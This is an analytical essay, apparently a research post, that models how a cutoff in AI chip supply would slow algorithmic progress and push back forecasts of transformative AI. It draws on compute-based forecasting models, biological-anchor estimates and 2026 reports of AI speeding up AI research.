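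Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need the same chips as training runs. If software progress depends on an ever-growing supply of chips, it would fade after a cutoff and capability would level off. But software might improve faster and faster on the chips already installed if AI systems can do enough of the research themselves.

### A model in which compute drives software

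The forecast for which Whitfill and colleagues ran their within-family test rests on two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the factor by which algorithms multiply it. The second comes from the economics of innovation and describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes with more of it. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, it does less, perhaps because experiments run at the same time overlap. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

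growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

With E fixed, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. For software to keep improving at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore,

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E,

where g stands for a continuous growth rate. Now suppose that the horizon rises as the power γ of effective compute, and that training and experiments take constant shares of a total that grows at the rate g. Then

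g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Everything in front of g is constant, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Combined with their slope of 0.45 for γ, this implies that horizons should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. That is fairly close to what happened from 2018 to 2025, when OpenAI's research compute and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate.

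Adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result only slightly. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and on the assumption that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It has models reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the gains from compute also shrink as runs get larger, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

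These dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolate from past growth that they assume was constant, with horizons doubling every seven months, but the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* describes a doubling time of about three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. The faster growth may still be consistent with the link to compute, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. The essay argues that they could probably keep doing so for little more than another year.

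### Extending the model to a cutoff

Whitfill and colleagues modelled slower growth in compute, not a halt, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results. Their proportional rule describes only the long run. Applied from the first day of a halt, it would wrongly imply that software stops improving immediately. They could ignore the adjustment period because software reaches its long-run rate within months when compute is growing fast. With a frozen stock of compute, the adjustment lasts for many years.

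Suppose E is constant and software starts out improving at the rate g₀. The second equation then makes A^β rise in a straight line:

A^β = A₀^β × (1 + β × g₀ × t), so A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β).

The growth rate at time t is g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t). It falls steadily but never reaches zero. If algorithms start out improving threefold a year, g₀ is ln 3, or 1.10.

| β | Software gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Yearly gain by year 5 |
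|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder) | 3.0 | 243 | 59,049 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 32 | 197 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 14 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

At β = 1, software improves 6.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. The growth rate halves after 1/(β × g₀), which is 11 months at β = 1 and 22 months at β = 0.5.

Past data on how fast software improved while compute grew give only the ratio λ/β, not β itself. If that ratio is close to 1, β is close to λ. Values between 0.5 and 1 seem reasonable for λ, which would put the five-year gain between 6.5-fold and 14-fold. With a slope of 0.45, that gain would lengthen time horizons by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, compared with about 380 if they had kept doubling every seven months for five more years.

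Even if algorithms are now improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's higher estimate, the five-year gain at β = 1 would be only 12.5-fold, compared with 100,000-fold if that rate continued.

The formula also shows how much software progress a developer loses by moving chips from research to its largest run. The developer in the earlier example uses 10% of its chips for that run, 40% for research and 50% for serving users. If it raises the run's share to 40% by cutting research to 10%, it loses three quarters of its experiments. At λ = β = 1, software would then improve 2.4-fold in five years instead of 6.5-fold. The run would be four times larger but its algorithms 2.7 times worse, so the developer would still come out ahead, but by much less than fourfold.

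### How much of the progress came from scale?

The extension treats better algorithms as equally useful at every size of run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

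Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. The biggest innovation of the period was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time. In experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the reduction is 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

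Gains of this kind can look like steady algorithmic progress even when developers invent nothing new. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer at ever larger sizes, its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The improvement relative to the LSTM would end as soon as runs stopped growing, rather than fading gradually as in the table above. Estimates of software progress that assume equal gains at every scale, including the one Ho and colleagues derived from their capability index, may therefore misattribute progress from compute to algorithms.

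Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute, including one caused by chip supply, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Their evidence for the size of the effect is limited, because they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, and their study ends in 2023. The changes made to the Transformer after 2017 helped about equally at every model size they tested, so similar improvements should keep working on a fixed stock of chips, although most of the past changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The Transformer would also keep its advantage after a cutoff, since frontier runs would stay as large as they were.

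Finding the next innovation of that kind is a harder problem. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides advances into those that depend on large compute and those that do not. The compute-dependent advances had no effect on a small test model or made it slightly worse, while the others improved models of every size. The most important advances tended to be compute-dependent, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might discard them.

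Many useful ideas, however, need very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, although the requirements of the more compute-intensive ones have been doubling every year. After a cutoff, a leading developer would still have hundreds of thousands of chips for experiments, more than any laboratory had when it made those discoveries.

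Researchers would also look for different kinds of algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if compute grows enough to exploit them, so capability stops rising some time after compute does. But they point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because their runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting shortage, developers would have reason to search for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as university groups already do.

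### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their main equation and acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. The opposing view is that good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them better, make fewer mistakes and learn more from each result. If AI systems can do the work of many such researchers, a fixed stock of chips may not limit progress.

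Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses it to combine research compute K and cognitive labour L into a single measure of research effort. With equal weights, a standard form is

effort = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour and the same compute | Effort with unlimited labour |
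|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If σ is below 1, even an infinite number of researchers would soon run out of useful work for lack of chips. If σ is above 1, they could keep finding ways around the shortage.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how laboratories responded to changes in their relative price, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether they must, but that if they do, the limited evidence points against a software-driven intelligence explosion.

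If experiments must be near frontier scale, which would rule out an explosion, a cutoff would slow software progress less than the table for different values of β implies. Past growth in experimental compute would have gone mostly into making each experiment larger, so the number of near-frontier experiments per year would have stayed roughly constant while software improved threefold a year. Once frontier runs stopped growing, the same chips could support that number every year. The exception is a developer that pools chips for a much larger run. If its runs become ten times larger, it can run only a tenth as many experiments of comparable size.

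### When progress would speed up on fixed hardware

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which capability grows faster and faster although compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. It follows a loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates if

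return to research × extra effort from capability × extra capability from algorithms > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They set the return to research, λ/β in the notation above, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

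They then estimate how much each point has actually sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, this comes to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The loop was therefore about 0.6 times as strong as it needed to be. They stress that the figure is rough and has probably been rising.

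The slope of 6.5 points and the 9% speed-up may both overstate the strength of the loop. The slope is equivalent to 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while comparisons within Llama generations gave 7 to 11. The higher figure comes from a regression across different models, and larger models also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. With the within-family slopes, the threshold would be 21% to 33% a point instead of 15%. The 9% treats a speed-up in researchers' work as an equal speed-up in research as a whole, which also depends on compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% a point. On these assumptions, the strength of the loop is closer to 0.2 than 0.6.

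A loop that is too weak for acceleration still helps. If p is its strength, AI makes up for a share p of the slowdown that harder ideas cause, and the extension to a cutoff keeps its form with β × (1 − p) in place of β:

| Strength of the loop, p | Five-year software gain at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 41 |
| 1 | 243 | 243 |

At p = 1, software keeps improving threefold a year indefinitely, and at higher values the rate of improvement rises over time. With p = 1.25 and β = 1, the formula reaches infinity after 3.6 years. In practice, something the model leaves out would have become the limit by then.

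The table assumes that p stays the same, but there are reasons to expect it to fall on fixed hardware. AI systems that do research need chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on how more efficient software lets the same chips run more of these systems, but its model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Adding more AI researchers may also bring little progress. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model whose training programmers compete to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were still finding improvements, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The Decoder notes that METR tested none of the models released after Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the newest agents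 may already get further before they stall.

### What the laboratories saw in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training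 compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Algorithms are only one of the two sources of effective compute, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

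None of this happened on fixed hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Ten times the labour then makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute grows with it. AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra chips are counted. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because most research compute goes to experiments. METR may have better evidence on this point, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

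*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) bears more directly on a chip shortage because it measures how efficiently AI models use experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. At λ = β = 1, it would raise the five-year software gain from 6.5-fold to about 14-fold. AI models' efficiency on this measure had also been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If that trend continued, it would make up for the lost growth in compute several times over. It probably can't continue for long, since even a perfect researcher has to run some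 experiments. The eight tasks are also a small sample of frontier research, limited to work that a coding agent can carry out.

AI agents still help much more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The agents also use a lot of computing. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users among the researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. After a cutoff, those agents would compete for chips with experiments, training and paying customers.

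Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually good score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change was very recent. If DeepMind's October account is right, heavy use of AI in research does not by itself produce an acceleration like Anthropic's.

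Suppose nevertheless that on the day of a cutoff, Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as the old rate of threefold a year. The existing chips would sustain that pace at first, however much of the acceleration they had caused. At β = 1, software would gain 15-fold over five years with no feedback from better AI, and about 107-fold with a feedback loop of strength 0.6. On a logarithmic scale, the larger gain is not far below the old trend's 243-fold.

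Under most of these assumptions, the five-year gain is between about 6-fold and 40-fold, with a substantial chance of 100-fold or more if the acceleration at Anthropic is real and spreads. Effective compute grew 15-fold a year on the old trend, so a 6.5-fold gain equals 0.7 years of former progress, a 40-fold gain 1.4 years and a 107-fold gain 1.7 years. Even a threefold improvement every year would deliver only two years of former progress in five years. To restore the old pace on a frozen stock of chips, software alone would have to improve 15-fold a year, which requires a stronger feedback loop than any published estimate for 2026.

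## Would a frozen compute ceiling stop short of transformative AI?

A 100-day run on every AI chip now in operation would use about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Nobody knows whether that is enough to build transformative AI. Researchers have based estimates of the required compute on the human brain, the share of work AI could do, and scaling laws. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because they set different thresholds and assume algorithms from different years.

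### The biological anchors

The best-known estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The brain shows that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence, but "the compute that trained the brain" can mean several things, so Cotra used six hypotheses, which she called anchors.

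As Epoch AI explains, the lifetime anchor counts the computing a brain does from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three anchors combine the brain's speed with scaling laws for neural networks:

training compute = F × H × D.

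F is the computing the model does per second of experience, H is the number of seconds before it learns how well it did (the "horizon"), and D is the number of episodes it needs. Multiplying an F of 10^16, an H of 30 seconds and a D of 3 × 10^13 gives about 10^31 FLOP. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to 12 days and long ones up to 32 years. Moving from short to medium, or from medium to long, raises the requirement at least a thousandfold.

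Cotra expected better algorithms to halve these requirements every two to three and a half years. She capped the total reduction by 2100 at about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and about 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. Algorithms have improved much faster than she expected. A threefold gain each year halves the requirement in under eight months and compounds to a 729-fold gain (3^6) over the six years since 2020. Halving every three years would have produced only a fourfold gain over the same period.

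At threefold a year, the ceiling in terms of 2020 algorithms is

1.2 × 10^29 × 729 = 8.7 × 10^31 FLOP.

To compare the ceiling with Cotra's distribution, suppose that each anchor's uncertainty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. This simplifies her actual curves. The ceiling is 0.94 orders of magnitude, or 0.47 standard deviations, above the short-horizon median, so on this assumption there is a 68% chance that the short-horizon requirement is below the ceiling.

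| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's halving time (years) | Chance that the requirement is below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 | 98% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 | 68% |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 22% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 10% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 | 0% |

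Cotra kept the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The weighted total is

0.05 × 98% + 0.20 × 68% + 0.10 × 22% + 0.30 × 10% = 24%.

Changing the standard deviation to 1.5 or 3 orders of magnitude would move this share only to 22% or 26%. The share depends much more on how much software has improved in the past. It is 10% with Cotra's own halving times and 52% if algorithms have improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's higher estimate. A more practical run, in which one developer used 40% of its chips for 11 months, would be one-seventh the size of the ceiling and cover 18%.

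If the largest training run so far used 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the lower of the earlier estimates, then 11% of the distribution lies at or below the compute already used. Assuming that today's models fall short of Cotra's threshold, that 11% can be ruled out, and the remaining possibilities become more likely. The next table gives the share before and after this correction, using the range of software gains from the previous section.

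| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Software gain since 2020 | Share of distribution covered | Share after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at a cutoff in December 2026 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 729 | 24% | 14% |
| Same ceiling five years later, software gains 6.5-fold | 1.2 × 10^29 | 4,700 | 30% | 22% |
| Same ceiling five years later, software gains 40-fold | 1.2 × 10^29 | 29,000 | 38% | 30% |
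| Largest run five years from now without a cutoff | 5.5 × 10^29 | 177,000 | 51% | 45% |

By Cotra's 2020 numbers, a cutoff now would reduce the chance of transformative AI within five years from 45% to between 22% and 30%. The true gap is probably wider, because the frozen cases assume that every chip in the world is used in a single run, while the last row assumes an ordinary run by one developer.

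Few people would use those numbers unchanged today. Cotra's own median date was about 2050 in the report, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale and the current boom, but concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues more harshly that unsound timelines like this one influenced funding at the expense of saner views. In November 2026, Cotra herself wrote that naively extrapolating Anthropic's recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

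### Davidson's model and the direct approach

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model uses a stricter threshold. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His best guess was that, with algorithms from about 2022, training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP, and training AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32 FLOP.

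After four years of threefold software progress a year, the present ceiling is about 10^31 in those units. That is a tenth of Davidson's 20% threshold and a hundred-thousandth of the amount required for AGI. A further software gain of 6.5- to 40-fold would raise the ceiling close to the 20% threshold or past it, but AGI would still require at least 2,500 times more.

Davidson based his requirement largely on the biological anchors, so it adds little independent evidence. It also fits poorly with what AI can already do. On his scale, AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks would need a training run about a thousand times larger than today's largest, yet OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI research is only a small part of the economy, but this result suggests that his thresholds are too high. The model's feedback loop, in which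 partly automated research improves both chips and software, holds up better. A cutoff would break the hardware half of that loop. In a newer toy model of Davidson's, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can sustain an acceleration.

Epoch AI's direct approach, also from 2023, bases its estimate on the Chinchilla scaling law rather than on the brain. Its threshold is a model whose writing an expert could not distinguish from a human expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. Such a model could do the work behind the paper, but a less convincing imitator might already be transformative, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

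The reducible loss is, in effect, the evidence per token that a text came from a machine. An ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs total evidence of ln 9, or 2.2. People are worse judges and need s times as much text, so fooling them for K tokens requires a reducible loss of

2.2 × s / K.

The table applies this to a text of 20,000 tokens. The values of s are illustrative. The last column uses constants that Epoch AI researchers published in 2024 after finding the original Chinchilla fit faulty.

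| Text a person needs, relative to an ideal judge (s) | Compute with the original fit (FLOP) | Compute with the 2024 fit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10^39 | 7 × 10^35 |
| 50 times | 3 × 10^34 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 300 times | 2 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^27 |

The corrected fit lowers the middle estimate about 300-fold, to nine times the present ceiling of 10^31 FLOP. Five years of software progress on frozen chips could close most or all of that gap. But the estimates in the outer rows still differ by eight orders of magnitude, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in s becomes a very large error in FLOP. The approach also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the runs used to fit it. For both reasons, it can't show that the ceiling is too low.

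### Why a freeze could mean decades

If the compute needed for transformative AI could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much of that range developers cover that year. On the old trend, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. With a frozen chip stock, and ideas getting harder to find at β = 1 in the software model, the first tenfold gain would take 8 years and the second another 82. At β = 0.5, the two gains would take 4 and 12 years. Either way, developers would reach a threshold a few orders of magnitude above the ceiling much later in the century, instead of in the early 2030s.

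*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress only to Moore's law and growing investment, and expects that a pause would scare off investors and leave only Moore's law. A chip cutoff would slow progress more, since Moore's law also needs working leading-edge fabs. The blog Cold Takes argued that continued growth would probably make even the most demanding anchors (estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI) affordable this century, but that conclusion depends on that growth continuing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expected progress to slow as training compute and the number of researchers grew more slowly, before counting any help from AI.

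The main reply is that AI has already done much of what should have been out of reach under the higher anchors. The medium- and long-horizon estimates are based on the assumption that a model learns long tasks from very long training episodes. Current agents learned mostly from text and much shorter exercises, yet they carry out work lasting hours. This counts against those anchors, though such work is still far shorter than tasks lasting months, and software tasks are easier to check than most work.

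If the short-horizon anchor alone is right, there is a 54% chance that the present ceiling is high enough for transformative AI, after excluding the compute requirements that past runs have already met. That chance rises to 72% after five years of slow software progress. The corresponding chance without a cutoff is 97%. The choice of anchor therefore matters more than any of the multipliers for pooling or longer runs.

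Good benchmark results don't show which anchor is right. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect equally fast progress on benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks measure it poorly. It gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that it is several decades away.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Most recent forecasts extrapolate from what AI can do now rather than from comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect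 an SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimate that AI has sped up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Extrapolating recent progress in research judgement linearly gives an SAR before the end of 2027, while extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The median date in their full model is February 2027, counting only runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate.

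Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those programmers. The model therefore infers the compute requirement from recent trends, which occurred while compute was growing fast.

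Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

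The record of past forecasts gives mixed support to these dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that almost everyone except AI company leaders had expected too little progress. But Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

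The forecasts also depend on research skills that are hard to measure. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model to separate two of them: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at scale, and judging whether a better score means a better model. In this version, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI learns both skills at the same rate, and in February 2029 if it learns the second much more slowly.

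### What a cutoff would do to these dates

Compute grows on a fixed path in both the AI Futures model and ronbodkin's model, at about 180% a year in the latter, so neither forecasts what would happen after a cutoff. The closest evidence comes from models of deliberate slowdowns.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Research continues during the pause, and better methods make up for most of the lost time.

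Keeping new models out of AI research has a much larger effect. If companies waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve the next one, Lifland estimates that an SAR would come about two months later and TED-AI three and a half to five months later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same underlying forecasting model and finds a delay of about four months for superintelligence. During each wait, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

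The closest comparison to a cutoff is a limit on research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on improving capabilities. The company in their illustrative example spends 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If a developer's compute stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a cutoff would leave it 4.3 times smaller than it would have been after 19 months. A cutoff therefore resembles a cap that hardly restricts research at first but gets tighter every year.

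The delay would depend on how close the milestone was. Suppose that software is now improving 2.5 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as threefold a year, and would keep doing so without a cutoff. Suppose also that pooling and longer runs replace the lost growth in training compute. The software model at β = 1 then gives these dates for a cutoff in December 2026:

| Date without a cutoff | Software gain needed | Date with a feedback loop of 0.6 | Date without feedback from AI |
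|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 5-fold | October 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| End of 2027 | 18-fold | Late 2028 | Early 2033 |
| End of 2028 | 280-fold | 2034 | After 2100 |

A cutoff would delay a milestone that is seven months away by three to eleven months. It would delay one that is two years away by at least six years, and probably more, because pooling and longer runs could replace only about two years of lost growth. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a cutoff now would probably come too late to prevent an SAR, but if its dates are even a year or two too early, the cutoff could delay one for a long time.

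### Cutoffs in 2023, 2026 and 2028

The ceiling also depends on the date of the cutoff. The next table uses the 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023, the 40 million running now, and the 250 million that would exist at the end of 2028 if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Every run lasts 100 days. The last two columns give the share of Cotra's distribution that the ceiling covers, without removing the part that past runs have already tested.

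| Cutoff at the end of | Ceiling (FLOP) | With 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Share covered at the cutoff | Share covered five years later, software gains 6.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 7% | 11% |
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 8.7 × 10^31 | 24% | 30% |
| 2028 | 7.5 × 10^29 | 4.9 × 10^33 | 39% | 47% |

If the cutoff had come in 2023, even a training run on all of those chips would have reached only 8 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms by late 2028. The largest run so far has reached about 10^30, so the equivalent of today's frontier models would probably not have arrived until about 2029.

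Delaying the cutoff from 2026 to 2028 would raise the ceiling 56-fold, measured as the compute that 2020 algorithms would need for the same results. Better chips multiply the ceiling by about six and better software by about nine. Five years of slow software progress after a 2026 cutoff would produce a smaller gain.

### Building one system and running millions

It takes far fewer chips to train a transformative system once than to run enough copies to change the economy. Cotra's definition doesn't account for this difference, because she assumes that people can use the software wherever it is profitable. After a cutoff, the chips to run it would be too scarce for that.

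Suppose a run at the present ceiling of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP produces such a system. By the usual rules of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the model has N parameters, where

120 × N² = 1.2 × 10^29, so N ≈ 3.2 × 10^13.

Each token it generates then takes 2N FLOP, or about 6 × 10^13. A copy that produces 20 tokens a second at 20% utilisation needs about six H100e, so the 40 million H100e now running could support a little over six million copies. With a mixture-of-experts model, the same chips could support several times more.

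Six million AI copies working as researchers would be an enormous addition to the few thousand people who work on frontier AI, but running them would leave no chips for their experiments. They would matter much less to the wider economy. Working around the clock, they would put in the hours of about 27 million full-time employees, less than 1% of the world's workforce. Each copy might be far more productive than a person, but a fixed number of copies raises output once and does not by itself keep it growing. Further growth would have to come from more efficient software, the copies' discoveries, or new chip factories.

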